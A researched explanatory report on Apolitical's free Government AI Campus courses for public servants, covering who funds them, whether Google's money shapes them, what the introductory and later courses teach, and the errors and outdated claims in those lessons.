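# Apolitical's AI courses for public servants

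## Who makes the courses, who pays for them and who can take them?

Apolitical is a London company that runs an online learning platform and community for people who work in government. Since July 2023 it has offered free courses on artificial intelligence (AI) through a programme called the Government AI Campus. The Campus also runs events, hosts a discussion community and offers the AI Readiness Check, a six-minute questionnaire in which officials rate how well prepared they or their organisations are for AI.

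The courses aim to give public servants AI literacy, which means understanding what AI can do, where it fails and what risks it carries well enough to use it or judge its use. Much of the teaching concerns generative AI tools such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which produce text, images, code or other content in response to an instruction. An official might ask such a tool to draft a letter or summarise a long report, and needs to know that it can invent facts. Apolitical pitches each course at one of three levels: awareness for newcomers, practitioner for staff with some grounding, and leadership for senior officials.

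### A private company close to government

Robyn Scott, the chief executive, and Lisa Witter co-founded Apolitical. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for APOLITICAL GROUP LIMITED*, it has been a private limited company since October 2015. Its closeness to government can make this easy to miss. Dunton (2026) called it a "Cabinet Office-affiliated global network" in *AI curiosity and climate change*, an article for the trade publication Civil Service World. The Cabinet Office is the department at the centre of the UK government. Apolitical says it has more than 500,000 verified public servants as members, in 170 countries.

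According to Apolitical's *Government is critical to solving global challenges*, the company is a for-profit business with impact investors (who want a social return as well as a financial one) and has received a European Union research grant. It is also a certified B Corporation, a label for companies that meet set social and environmental standards. Apolitical's *News* page records that it raised £5 million from investors in March 2022, partly to expand its training on climate policy.

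Apolitical earns money from governments. According to Apolitical's *For Governments*, they can buy its courses or commission new ones. By August 2026 Apolitical was also marketing Futura, an AI platform meant to show an institution where AI would help it most and to build the skills to use it. Apolitical is therefore a commercial business, but donors pay for its free AI courses.

### The case for training

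Apolitical argues that officials took up generative AI before their employers taught them how to use it. The main figures come from *The Government AI Campus In Action* (2025), Apolitical's report on the programme's first two years.

| Share of respondents who | June 2024 (592 people) | July 2025 (304 people) |
|---|---|---|
| use generative AI at work | 59% | 82% |
| have received guidance on using it | 35% | 51% |
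| have received AI training | 15% | 25% |

By these figures, the share of people with training rose, but the share using AI rose faster, and the gap between them grew from 44 to 57 percentage points.

The respondents are unlikely to represent public servants in general. Apolitical describes its polls as covering "public servants engaged on the AI Campus", so respondents had already sought out a programme about AI. The 2024 figures come from a survey and the 2025 figures from a community poll, so the two columns may also reflect different kinds of respondent. Apolitical recruited for a generative AI survey, probably the June 2024 one, in *Building AI capability in government*, a blog post for LOTI, a London local-government innovation body. The post also promoted the Campus and stated that 60% of public servants already used generative AI. Samples of this size would normally be large enough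 to detect changes as big as those in the table, but their size does not correct for who chose to answer.

A wider survey suggests how much this could matter. New Zealand's Public Service Commission found in its 2025 census of public servants that 33% had ever used AI for work and 14% used it regularly. The 33% is less than half of Apolitical's figure, even though it counts anyone who had ever used AI for work. The comparison is limited because the surveys asked different questions and New Zealand is only one country.

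The claim that officials lack training is better supported than the exact percentages. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, also found in a survey of public-sector workers that demand for generative AI training outpaced supply. In that survey, 51% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had any formal policy on generative AI. The demand has lasted within Apolitical's own network. In its *What is top of mind for public servants in 2026* (2026), 39% named AI training as their top request.

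### From 10,000 places to one million

Apolitical presented the Campus on 6 July 2023 at an online event advertised as *How public servants & policymakers can prepare for the age of AI* (2023). The founding funders were Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm) and the Rockefeller Foundation (an American charity). They backed a programme for 10,000 policymakers, and Apolitical offered the same number of free places.

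The pilot phase passed its target. By June 2024 it had trained 13,000 public servants, according to Tech.eu's *Apolitical granted $5M from Google.org for government AI training* (2024). That month Google.org gave Apolitical a further $5 million, and Apolitical aimed to reach one million government workers over the next two years, a hundred times the pilot's target.

The grant was to pay for five new courses, briefings for senior decision-makers, a series of expert commentary, and new tools and frameworks. It would also support translation into ten languages, case studies from particular countries, and work with local AI experts and government ministries. These last three items matter for a course with a worldwide audience, since an example from a British department may mean little to an official in Indonesia or Brazil.

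Much of the list has since appeared. Apolitical's *Courses* catalogue contained seven AI courses in August 2026, six of them launched after the grant. By July 2025 learners could take the courses in 11 languages, seven of them European (English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German and Polish) and the other four Arabic, Indonesian, Korean and Japanese. In May 2026 Apolitical (2026) put the number at 12 and the launch "less than a year ago", which can only refer to the multilingual version. It is harder to tell how widely the courses use local case studies. Apolitical's 2025 report still listed "contextualised case studies" among its plans for government partners.

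The deadline has also moved. Two years from the grant would have been June 2026, but in May 2026 Apolitical gave the end of that year as its deadline for training one million public servants.

### How a course is made

An in-house learning designer researches and writes each course, and a learning design manager reviews it against the company's editorial standards. Apolitical also brings in subject experts to help design or review many of its courses, and interviews public servants so that the material fits their work. Production takes several months, and each lesson goes through several rounds of editorial, teaching and subject review. Apolitical says its reviewers include professors from Oxford and Stanford. Lessons have numbered references, with the sources listed in expandable boxes at the bottom of the page.

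This process looks respectable as Apolitical describes it, but the description does not mention the translated versions, so a ministry that plans to use a translation would do well to have a local expert read it first.

In its general course FAQ, Apolitical says its designers use AI as a tool while they research and write, but that "none of our lessons or courses are generated by AI". In its current help-centre answer, Apolitical says AI helps its designers "research, curate and write our courses" and that several people shape and edit every element, but it doesn't repeat the denial. The two accounts can both be true, because a designer can use AI to help with a paragraph without having it generate the whole lesson. Apolitical doesn't disclose in either account how much of a typical lesson began as AI output. More detail would be welcome, since the programme teaches officials to be open about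 their own use of AI.

Some courses also include a Course Assistant, a chatbot that answers questions and recaps key points using the course and a selection of extra resources. Apolitical warns learners to check the chatbot's answers for accuracy. Other AI features can adapt an activity to a learner's job, act out a scenario or comment on written answers. According to Apolitical, learning designers write the instructions behind these features, colleagues review them, and the team tests them against expert judgement before learners see them. Apolitical does not give the test results.

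### Registration and certificates

People must apply for an Apolitical account. Apolitical automatically approves applicants with a recognised government email address, and its staff aim to review the rest within 72 hours, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

According to Apolitical's *Who can join the community?*, the platform accepts civil servants and elected officials at every level of government, from local councils to international bodies. It also admits senior academics, think-tank staff, and people at foundations and non-governmental organisations whose work bears on policy. Journalists, undergraduates, lobbyists and most people from private companies cannot join. Schoolteachers and medical professionals are also ineligible, even though many are public employees, because Apolitical has not designed its product for them. These rules apply to Apolitical's own platform. Some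 governments also offer the introductory course through their national training sites.

All seven AI courses are free to learners. Some of Apolitical's other courses, including one on quantum computing, are labelled "premium" and cost money. A government that wants a tailored version of the AI curriculum has to arrange it with the company.

Learners earn a certificate of completion by working through the essential lessons and marking each one as complete. They can download the certificate when the progress bar reaches 100%. Quizzes and discussions are optional. Courses have no compulsory assessment unless they state otherwise, and Apolitical tells learners in *Do I need to complete any exams quizzes or essays to pass* that there is "no need to sweat about your quiz results".

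Awarding a certificate for clicking through the lessons is a reasonable choice for busy adults who study voluntarily, but the certificate does not show that the holder understood the lessons or can use an AI tool safely. Apolitical does not say in its published answers whether any outside body accredits the certificate, so an official who needs formal credit may want to ask before enrolling.

### Does Google's money shape the teaching?

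Google sells AI tools and wants governments as customers, and its philanthropic arm is paying to train public servants to use AI. The obvious worry is that Google could influence what the courses teach. Apolitical responds on the introductory course's page, where it says next to the funders' names that all its course content is "independently researched and designed by Apolitical, with and for governments".

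The first reason to want more than that assurance is the size of the grant, which was worth roughly £4 million at the exchange rate of the time. Apolitical raised not much more than that from investors in its entire 2022 round. Endole's *Apolitical Group Limited*, a summary of the company's filed accounts, shows 47 employees in 2024 and £4.05 million in the bank at the end of that year. It does not show turnover, so outsiders cannot work out what share of Apolitical's income comes from Google.org, though it could be large for a company of this size.

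Google has also continued to work with Apolitical. Google.org supported a database of government AI projects that Apolitical launched in July 2026, and Apolitical is a partner in Google.org's $30 million fund for AI in public services. Google's government-relations staff take an interest as well. The press release for Apolitical's (2025) report on the Campus quoted Google's vice president of government affairs and public policy for emerging markets. Google's public policy website published *Building Skilled Governments*, an interview with Scott, and Apolitical announced its May 2026 figures at Google's I/O conference. Google funds other providers too, and has announced $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce, including $5 million for InnovateUS, an American provider of free courses. All this suggests that Google sees AI training as useful to its standing with governments,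 but it does not show that Google changed any of the lessons.

Apolitical's *For Enterprises* invites businesses to "imprint their knowledge into course content" and lists Google, Microsoft and Google Quantum AI as supporters. The offer covers courses on a business's specialist subjects. The clearest example is a quantum computing course that Apolitical developed with Google Quantum AI, which is not part of the Campus. The offer shows that Apolitical is willing to let companies help shape some of what it teaches officials, but it is not evidence that Google wrote any part of the AI courses.

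However, the Rockefeller Foundation has no AI product to sell. Apolitical also invited Gary Marcus, a psychologist well known for criticizing current AI, to speak at the launch event, which suggests it did not want only praise for the technology. Outside academics have reviewed courses, including Keegan McBride, formerly of the Oxford Internet Institute, who reviewed the introductory one. These are safeguards against factual error and crude promotion.

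They offer less protection against a shared assumption that governments should adopt AI, which a course can make without recommending any product. Apolitical told officials in its launch notice that "AI is not a fad - it's the future", and complained in its 2025 report that public discussion had focused too much on automation and job losses. That outlook suits Google, and it also suits Apolitical, which has its own AI platform to sell. It could therefore influence the courses even if Google.org never commented on a draft.

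The grant announcement does not mention any right for Google.org to review content, or any rule against it, so it is unclear whether Google.org can comment on drafts. Apolitical could easily support its claim of independence by publishing the relevant terms of the grant. Until it does, the best evidence about its independence is the teaching, including a practice exercise in the introductory course that names commercial chatbots.

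## What does the introductory course teach?

Apolitical publishes most of its introductory course, "Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government", on open web pages, so anyone can check the lessons for signs of Google's influence. The course is for public servants and policymakers who are new to AI, and it takes between 3 hours 35 minutes and 4 hours. By the end, learners should be able to define AI, recognise its main benefits and risks in government, find good uses for it and discuss how to use it responsibly.

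Apolitical launched the course in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out. Its reviewer, Keegan McBride, was then a research lecturer in AI, government and policy, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Keegan McBride* page. He also co-wrote *Hello, World* (2019), a guide to AI for officials. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the guide, which is one of the course's main sources and is cited in at least four lessons. McBride was therefore well placed to catch misreadings of the guide, but a less suitable judge of whether the course relied on it too much.

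### Section 1: What is AI?

The opening lesson, *Find out what you don’t know*, has a quiz on the history of AI. Learners are free to guess and pick up the answers as they go.

Apolitical defines AI as computer systems that can perform tasks that typically require human intelligence, and notes that scientists and policymakers disagree about the definition. The lesson divides AI into two kinds. In rules-based AI, programmers write the rules. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1964, searched a user's message for keywords and sent back a pre-written reply when it found a match. In machine learning, a computer picks up patterns from large amounts of data. ChatGPT and the recommendations on streaming services work this way.

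Learners answer the question "When did you last use AI?" at the start and end of the lesson. In between, they read that spam filters, self-checkouts and traffic lights can all count as AI, so many will change their answer. This is a good way to make the subject feel more familiar.

The lesson contains two mistakes, though neither would do an official much harm at work. Apolitical dates scientific work on intelligent machines to the middle of the 19th century, when it must mean the 20th. It also gives spam filtering as an example of rules-based AI, although modern filters rely heavily on machine learning.

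### Section 2: Identifying risks, preventing harm

Next, in the course's main exercise, Apolitical lists 14 ways a government might use AI and asks learners which could do the most harm and what those have in common. In the following lesson, Apolitical removes six of the uses as high-risk, leaving eight.

| Removed as high-risk | Left on the list |
|---|---|
| Detect welfare fraud | Manage procurement processes |
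| Predict protests and conflict | Optimise refuse collection |
| Match job seekers with jobs | Review air cargo records for threats |
| Identify vulnerable children | Predict energy consumption |
| Predict school dropouts | Respond to local residential issues |
| Predict criminal activity | Monitor the quality of medical supplies |
| | Transcribe parliamentary meetings |
| | Manage traffic flow |

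The sorting follows the rule that AI carries a greater risk of harm when it makes predictions about individuals or groups of people. Apolitical adds that AI does better in physical systems with reliable patterns, such as traffic and energy demand, than in decisions that call for context and human judgement. It also warns that the eight remaining uses still carry risks. Two case studies illustrate each side of the list.

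#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Apolitical tells learners that the Dutch tax authorities started using AI in 2004 to detect misuse of childcare benefits. The algorithm wrongly labelled more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters and disproportionately flagged parents with dual citizenship. Between 2005 and 2019 the authorities wrongly stopped many families' payments and made them pay back large sums. According to the lesson, the District Court of The Hague ruled in 2020 that the algorithm violated the right to respect for private and family life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

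The lesson is right about the harm to families and the fall of the cabinet, but the court ruling it describes was about a different system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI combined personal data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. On 5 February 2020 the court found that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The tax authorities used a separate risk model for childcare benefits. The lesson's footnote for the ruling cites a Library of Congress article about SyRI.

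The starting date is also wrong. The national childcare benefit only began in 2005, when the Childcare Act took effect, so AI could not have been checking claims for it in 2004. Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines*, dates the tax authorities' self-learning risk model to 2013.

Apolitical's "key learning" is that the Dutch government took 16 years to start repairing the damage done by an AI system. The delay was about seven years if counted from 2013. The earlier injustices had other causes, including a strict reading of the law under which a small error could cost parents a whole year's benefit. By blaming AI for the entire scandal, Apolitical obscures the role of legislators, officials and judges, which public servants could probably learn more from.

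#### The English children's services pilot

The other cautionary case is sounder. Apolitical describes a project by What Works for Children's Social Care, a UK government-funded body that published its findings in 2020. Researchers worked with four English local authorities to build models to predict whether a child's case would escalate. Social workers could in principle have used the predictions when deciding whether to intervene.

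The models missed four out of every five children at risk. The researchers reported finding no evidence that the models worked, and developed a standard way for other authorities to report similar pilots. The case complements the Dutch one well because the Dutch authorities accused innocent people, while the English models would have overlooked children who needed help. It also shows the value of testing a system and publishing a bad result before anyone relies on the system.

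#### Canadian air cargo and the limits of the rule

Transport Canada receives nearly one million air cargo records a year before the cargo is loaded. A full-time employee spending a minute on each could review about a tenth of them. In 2017 the department began a pilot to test whether machine learning could identify dangerous shipments, such as a bomb in a box. Apolitical reports that the system identified potentially high-risk shipments accurately and much faster than staff could, and quotes an estimate that AI could increase safety and security 15-fold. The estimate is based on AI reading every record instead of a small subset, so it describes how much cargo the system could cover and doesn't show that it would find 15 times as many bombs.

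Air cargo is a hard case for Apolitical's rule because each record can hold up to 100 fields, including the names and addresses of the sender and recipient. A prediction about a parcel can therefore be a prediction about its sender too. According to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Key Examples of AI in the Public Sector*, the Canadian team trained one version of its system on earlier records and staff's manual risk assessments. The team used another method to look for rare or unusual shipments. If staff had been too suspicious of senders from certain countries, a model trained on their assessments could have learned the same suspicion. There is no sign that this happened, but the Dutch case shows why someone should check for it.

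Air cargo may still belong on the safer side of the list, because a false alarm would usually mean an inspection or a delay, whereas Dutch parents lost money they lived on. However, the rule doesn't take the consequences of an error into account.

The rule also misses harm that involves no prediction about people. Apolitical places traffic management among the safer uses, but the EU's AI Act classes AI safety components in road traffic management as high-risk because a fault could cause a crash. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions of government* looked at 200 government uses of AI and found that every one could pose some risk without trustworthy design and use. Apolitical's rule works as a quick first filter, but an official with a real project should also ask what happens to people when the system is wrong and how they could challenge the result.

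#### The counterfeit-medicine app

The last case study, a private-sector pilot in Germany called TrueMed, is the weakest. Its smartphone app uses computer vision (software that interprets images) to detect counterfeit medicines. Apolitical presents the pilot as "slow, safe, secure and in the public interest", but gives no results and says the company was still testing the app's accuracy. An app that mistook a fake medicine for a genuine one could endanger a patient.

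Apolitical also misstates a background figure from the World Health Organization, saying that an estimated 10.5% of medicines worldwide are substandard or fake. The organisation's 2017 figure was for samples tested in low- and middle-income countries.

#### Law, costs and values

After the case studies, Apolitical turns to responsible use, where Paul Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, argues that a public body's decision has to meet the same legal requirements whether or not AI supported it. Human rights, equality, data protection and public records laws already apply, so officials do not need to wait for special AI legislation. They should first ask, "Is it legal for us to do this?"

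An official who answered that question about SyRI by checking only whether a law permitted it would have said yes, because Dutch legislation expressly authorised the system. The court then found that the legislation itself breached human rights law.

The lesson also covers the limits of cost-benefit analysis, in which officials add up the expected gains and losses and go ahead if the gains are larger. Shainaz Firfiray, a management lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, warns that values are hard to put into numbers and that the numbers can mask controversial judgements. In a benefits system, for example, someone has to decide how much recovered money would justify one false accusation against a parent, and the final total can hide that decision.

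Firfiray suggests that governments engage the public, strengthen cybersecurity, test the technology and share information about how their systems work. Apolitical presents these as ways to reconcile conflicting perspectives, which seems too hopeful. Testing can show how often a system makes mistakes, but not how many mistakes are acceptable, and people may still disagree after a good consultation. The lesson would be stronger if it explained who should decide when they do.

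### Section 3: How can AI help in your role?

Apolitical begins this section by explaining that governments have two roles in relation to AI. As a regulator, a government sets and enforces standards to protect the public. As a consumer, it wants to get the most out of AI systems, for example by saving staff time. These roles can conflict. A ministry that has paid for a system has a reason to judge its risks leniently, and a government that depends on a supplier may hesitate to regulate it. Apolitical asks learners when a government might favour its own interests as a consumer, but offers no examples or safeguards.

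#### Practising with chatbots

In the rest of the section, Apolitical describes a sandbox as a protected virtual environment where officials can test AI without affecting the public or government systems. It then invites learners into a "personal sandbox", where they try prompts in a free chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google Bard. They can ask for an explanation of quantum mechanics for a four-year-old, a holiday plan or a poem about the difficulties of being a public servant.

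A later lesson covers work tasks. Learners draft an email, summarise a passage from the course and ask the chatbot to estimate the value of their pension. The pension task is good practice in checking answers, because Apolitical tells learners to compare the estimate with their pension statement. The prompt includes the learner's age and years of service but not their salary or pension scheme, so learners should be suspicious of any figure the chatbot states confidently.

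The name "sandbox" is misleading because a personal account with a commercial chatbot is not a protected environment. Neither lesson explains what the chatbot company may do with the text that users enter. Apolitical limits the work tasks to hypothetical, anonymous or publicly available information, but it also suggests that people who face restrictions at work try the activities on a personal laptop or phone. That is harmless for a practice email, but officials who get used to it could later do the same with a real case file.

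#### A trick played with Google's chatbot

One lesson opens with a short text on the differences between human and artificial intelligence. Apolitical then reveals that Google Bard wrote it, and learners reread it to look for errors. The text describes AI systems as programmed with rules, although section 1 explained that machine learning works differently. It also describes AI as objective and free of bias, which the Dutch case contradicts.

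The lesson built around Bard's mistakes teaches an important habit, since learners discover that they may have trusted a passage because it read well. The lesson is also some evidence that Google did not use its influence to make the course flatter its products. Apolitical also names ChatGPT alongside Bard in its exercises, tells learners how to search for alternatives and encourages them to compare several tools.

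Apolitical's *Serve the public better* is less critical of another company, CitizenLab, a Belgian firm that makes software for public consultation. The lesson relies heavily on Vanja Pantic, CitizenLab's communications lead. Pantic reports that meeting people online increases participation twelvefold on average, and describes an election on a community engagement platform in which around 2,000 people chose representatives for a Latin American environmental treaty. The lesson offers no independent evidence for the twelvefold figure, and Pantic does not mention AI in the quoted description of the election. Learners should treat both as claims from someone whose employer sells such software.

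Other ideas in the lesson are more modest. Yoshi Manale, a city manager in the United States, suggests chatbots for common questions and faster replies to freedom of information requests. These uses are plausible, but Apolitical gives no results for them either.

### Section 4: Developing an AI mindset

The last section prepares learners to talk to their colleagues. Apolitical's *Driving innovation at a responsible pace* divides public servants into a small group of enthusiastic adopters, who worry that government will fall behind, and a cautious majority, who are unsure what their employers allow. Apolitical treats both attitudes as reasonable. It asks learners to decide where they stand between the two and then argue against their own position. This prepares them for a difficult meeting better than a list of benefits would.

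The course ends with a downloadable checklist. Apolitical's *Develop a shared understanding* gives learners 14 sets of questions to raise when they consider using AI. The first questions cover the problem that needs solving, who would benefit and whether AI is necessary. Later ones cover the worst case, who could be harmed, whether the team can test the tool safely and whether anyone has checked its output for accuracy. Apolitical describes the list as a first draft and says it does not replace official rules.

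Starting with the problem is sensible because it lets a team decide against AI. But the checklist leaves out some of the course's best material. It omits Waller's question about legality, although officials can partly cover it by asking whether a plan follows the principles of good public administration. It also has no direct question about personal data, who is accountable for mistakes, or how a citizen could appeal. A team that uses the list should add all four questions.

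One question on Apolitical's list is whether the team can clearly explain the logic behind the results. A team using a chatbot cannot fully do this, because even the companies that build large language models cannot. The team could still explain what it asked the chatbot to do, how it checked the answer and who made the final decision.

### How current is the text?

The public version online in August 2026 still reads largely like a course from 2023. Most obviously, it uses the name Google Bard, which Google changed to Gemini in February 2024. The old name is embarrassing but does little harm, because the prompts work just as well in newer chatbots.

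The course's material on the EU AI Act needs substantive updating. Apolitical describes the Act as a proposal, but it entered into force in August 2024 and its bans began to apply in February 2025. For officials in the EU, the checklist's question about the Act's risk levels therefore concerns binding law. The final Act bans AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. "Predict criminal activity", one of the 14 uses in the main exercise, can therefore be illegal in the EU, depending on how the system works.

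The course also shows learners an outdated poll, from May 2023, in which most respondents did not use ChatGPT. Apolitical's later polls found that most respondents used generative AI at work. A learner in 2026 is more likely to need help with how they already use AI than encouragement to try a chatbot.

The course's most serious problem is its account of what AI can do. On the main course page, Apolitical still tells learners that AI is not as "intelligent" as they first thought, and it also teaches that AI can only complement them and is no match for their creativity or judgement. That was a reasonable corrective in 2023, when many people were meeting fluent chatbots for the first time. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Officials who believe the older account could underestimate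 both how useful these systems are and how much damage they could do when acting with little supervision.

It also gives officials a poor reason to keep humans responsible for decisions. If people should decide only because AI is less capable, that reason weakens as AI improves. Waller's argument avoids this problem because a public body remains answerable for its decisions however capable its software becomes.

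Registered learners may see a more recent text. The course is compulsory for federal staff in the United Arab Emirates, and in Apolitical's *I learned to explain it in a way anyone could understand*, an official there recalls an example about Dubai Health using AI to detect diabetes. That example is not one of the four main case studies in the public version, so Apolitical may have adapted the course for some audiences. A government that plans to assign the course should check the version its staff will see, starting with the Dutch case and the EU AI Act.

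## What do the other courses add, and for whom?

Besides the introduction, Apolitical offers six free AI courses. One covers the technology and its risks in more depth, one is for senior officials and one teaches people to write better instructions for chatbots. The other three deal with healthcare, climate and procurement. The public outlines show what Apolitical wants each course to teach, though not how well the lessons teach it.

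| Course | Level | Audience | Launch | Partner or contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fundamentals for Public Servants | Practitioner | Staff who know the basics | August 2024 | Stanford Online and Stanford HAI |
| AI Leadership in Government | Leadership | Senior civil servants | April 2025 | T. Alexander Puutio; Leonardo Quattrucci (reviewer) |
| AI and the Future of Healthcare Systems | Practitioner | Non-technical officials | April 2025 | SDA Bocconi School of Management |
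| AI and Climate | Unstated | Climate staff and anyone curious | Due September 2025 | Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability |
| Effective Prompt Engineering for Public Servants | Unstated | Public servants in general | After July 2025 | Unstated |
| Smarter Procurement with AI | Unstated | People who work on procurement | After July 2025 | Unstated |

In July 2025 Apolitical had four AI courses and announced three more, on climate, procurement and "core AI skills". The prompt engineering course is almost certainly the "core AI skills" one, since no other new title in the catalogue fits.

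Governments also decide which courses their staff see. By July 2025 India and the United Arab Emirates had put only the introductory course on their national training platforms, while Brazil, Indonesia, Albania, Côte d'Ivoire and Uzbekistan had arranged training at all three levels.

### AI Fundamentals

"AI Fundamentals for Public Servants" is the natural next step after the introduction. It combines Apolitical's material with lectures from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). Learners first study how AI works, what it can do and what risks it carries. They then review current AI regulations, consider how these might change and analyse how several sectors use AI. By the end they should be able to explain the technology, analyse its risks to trust, fairness and privacy, and apply lessons from earlier AI experiments to new projects.

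The course's main framework is human-centred AI, which means judging a system by its effects on people as well as its technical performance. Suppose a housing department wants software to rank applications. A technical test might measure how often the software agrees with experienced staff. Human-centred reviewers would also ask whether applicants can challenge their ranking and whether staff would feel free to overrule it. These questions would fill the gap in the introductory course's rule for spotting risky uses.

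At launch, Apolitical described the course as suitable for public servants "at all levels", but it now places it at practitioner level. The two descriptions are compatible if "all levels" refers to seniority. Learners do not need a technical background, though complete newcomers would do better to start with the introduction.

People who already know the technology may still find the course useful. Edward Kipkalya, who trained in software engineering and works with young public servants in Kenya, told Apolitical that it helped him understand how to bring AI into a bureaucracy. Daniel Rosero of the Development Academy of the Philippines came away more focused on data governance, the rules for how an organisation collects, stores and uses data. Apolitical chose both men for its report, so they may be more satisfied than most learners.

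According to Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* (2025), the course had enrolled just over 1,700 people by January 2025, five months after its launch. By comparison, more than 3,500 joined Stanford HAI's own training series for American government employees in 2024.

Stanford's involvement gives the course academic authority that Apolitical could not supply alone, but the university is not a fully independent check on Google's influence. Stanford HAI's *Policymaker Education* page credits a Google.org gift for another of the institute's programmes, AI Leadership for Public Service. Apolitical and its main academic partner therefore share a donor, though this is not evidence that Google shaped the lectures.

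### AI Leadership

"AI Leadership in Government" is based on the idea that senior officials will get little from AI until their staff feel confident, safe and informed about using it. Puutio, a professor who writes about AI and leadership, helped design the course. According to Apolitical, leaders should finish it able to describe AI's strategic value, build a capable workforce and encourage experiments. They also draw up a personal plan for their organisation. AI for Good, a United Nations programme on AI, also presents the course on its *AI leadership in government* page.

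Some evidence supports the focus on staff. In the AI Readiness Check, Apolitical found that only 37% of the public servants who help deliver AI projects had a plan for building their own knowledge and skills. But strategy was also weak, since only about half of the 435 leaders who took the check said their organisation had a strategy for adopting AI.

In July 2024, Apolitical published an action plan for leaders that covers strategy, people and skills, and institutional governance. The leadership course deals mainly with people and skills, so a senior official deciding who approves AI projects or who answers for their mistakes should read the action plan as well.

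The course also assumes that leaders should adopt AI. They learn to foster a culture that "embraces AI", but none of the four stated outcomes concerns turning a project down or stopping one that has gone wrong. The course's reviewer, Leonardo Quattrucci, was unlikely to object. He is an adjunct professor at Sciences Po in Paris who has worked in the technology industry and favours adoption. In *Governments should focus on AI adoption, not just regulation*, he argues that governments must use AI if they want control over their future with it, though he also warns of dire consequences when critical functions take on too much new technology too quickly. A more sceptical second reviewer would still have been better placed to test the course's premise.

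### Prompt engineering

Prompt engineering means writing and refining instructions for a generative AI tool. "Effective Prompt Engineering for Public Servants" teaches officials to write prompts, evaluate the results critically and improve them over several attempts. The course includes practical activities and quizzes.

An invented example, which does not come from the course, shows why each step matters. A council officer has to tell households that their food waste collection will move from Tuesday to Thursday. If the officer types "Write a letter about the new bin day", the chatbot has to guess the date, the length and the readers. A better prompt supplies them:

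> Write a letter of no more than 150 words to households on the Eastfield estate. From 8 October we will collect food waste on Thursdays instead of Tuesdays. Other collections stay the same. Use short sentences, because some readers are still learning English. Use only these facts, and write CHECK wherever something is missing.

Suppose the draft reads well but ends with a promise to collect any missed bin within 24 hours, which the council never agreed to. The officer deletes the promise, tells the chatbot to make no commitments beyond the facts supplied, and checks the new draft against the council's decision. The better prompt saves some editing, but the officer still needs that check to find any false promises.

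Evaluating output is probably the skill on the course that will stay useful longest. Newer chatbots cope better with vague instructions, so wording tricks may matter less each year. Officials will still have to supply information a chatbot lacks, such as what a council has decided, and spot invented facts in its output. The outline does not mention what information officials may put into a prompt, so learners should check their employer's rules before they practise on real work.

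Apolitical had already taught the subject live in a September 2024 masterclass, *Designing Effective AI Prompts*, with an AI fellow from 10 Downing Street and a former assistant commissioner from Bermuda's privacy office. Officials can now also attend the *AI Skills Lab*, a monthly series of 30-minute online sessions in which public servants share tips on a single task, such as writing briefing notes, visualising data or making slide decks. Short sessions suit this subject because a speaker can show the latest version of a tool, whereas a full course takes months to produce.

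### Healthcare, climate and procurement

Of the three subject courses, the healthcare course leaves the most room for a health ministry to decide that an AI product is not worth the money. Apolitical wants learners to understand "if and how AI is worth investing in". It developed the course with SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, for officials without technical training. Learners study how health systems use AI, assess particular tools, estimate how ready their own system is, and outline realistic timelines for introducing AI.

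Tommaso Emanuelli, an adviser to the pharmacists' professional body in Turin, told Apolitical that the course covers both the problems and the advantages of AI. But he had already trained in machine learning, so his praise is weak evidence of how well the course works for the non-technical officials it is meant for.

"AI and Climate: Trade-offs and Transformation" uses case studies and Stanford experts to show how AI can help with planning resilient cities, protecting nature and switching to cleaner energy. Learners then consider the environmental impact of AI itself and what governments can do about it. This second part could also be useful outside climate departments, for example to a planning official reviewing an application for a data centre. Apolitical planned to launch the course in Brazil, at the National School of Public Administration's annual innovation week.

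The subject of "Smarter Procurement with AI" is slightly misleading for anyone who needs to buy an AI system, because the outline concentrates on using AI to improve procurement itself, for instance by finding bottlenecks and choosing tools to relieve them. Buying AI raises other questions, such as who owns the data, whether the government can audit the system and how it can leave the contract. Officials who need help with those may want to check the lesson list before they enrol.

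The course covers ethical and legal risks, which matter even when AI only assists with a purchase. If a tool scored bids wrongly, a company could lose a contract and the government could face a legal challenge, though Apolitical's introductory course lists managing procurement among the safer uses of AI.

### How officials learn about AI policy and regulation

The Campus's courses focus much more on applying AI than on governing it, although Apolitical describes the Campus as a hub for "governing and applying" AI. None of the seven courses in the catalogue is devoted to regulation. Learners review existing rules in one part of "AI Fundamentals", and the healthcare and procurement courses include regulatory or legal issues. The introductory course has a short lesson on the government's roles as regulator and consumer.

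Regulation is a minor topic even in "AI Fundamentals". Apolitical mentions it in the description of the lessons but not in any of the five learning outcomes. The course came out in the same month that the EU AI Act entered into force, so officials who want to rely on its account of European law should check when Apolitical last updated it.

They have to turn to recordings of live events for a fuller treatment. The main one is Apolitical's *Regulating AI* (2024), an online event on 22 May about regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, an organisation tests a new system under a regulator's supervision, and both can learn how the law applies before the system reaches the public. The introductory course's "personal sandbox" has no such supervision.

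The four speakers covered the UK, Norway and South America, including Brazil and Colombia. Two of them worked for data protection authorities, which have run some of these schemes because AI systems often process personal data. Apolitical also links to reports on sandboxes in Norway, Brazil, Mexico and Chile. These are good practical material for an official designing a sandbox, but they don't replace a course on how to write, enforce or comply with AI law.

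Apolitical has a commercial and practical reason to put regulation second, since fewer officials sign up for it. Apolitical gives these registration figures for its online events in 2024 and 2025:

| Event topic | Registrations |
|---|---|
| Using AI tools in government work | 2,757 |
| Speeding up work with AI | 2,408 |
| Designing effective prompts | 2,011 |
| Regulating AI | 845 |
| Open data in the age of AI | 636 |
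| Guarding democracy in the age of AI | 473 |

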